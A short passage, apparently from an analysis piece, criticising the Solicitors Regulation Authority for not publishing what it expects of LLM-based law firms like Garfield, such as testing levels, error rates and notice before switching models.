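For now, someone who wants to start a firm like Garfield can read the authorisation rules, the supervision guidance and the warning notice, and listen to Young's podcast interviews. She would not learn from them how much testing the SRA expects, what error rate it would tolerate, when she could stop checking every document, or whether she must tell the SRA before switching LLMs.

There is a reasonable case for deciding each application separately. A test designed for LawFairy's fixed rules would suit Garfield's LLMs badly, and detailed technical criteria could be out of date within a year. But the SRA could publish its reasons for each decision, as it already does for waivers, without committing itself to a general test. It has published why Garfield does not need an office, but not what it found when it examined the software.
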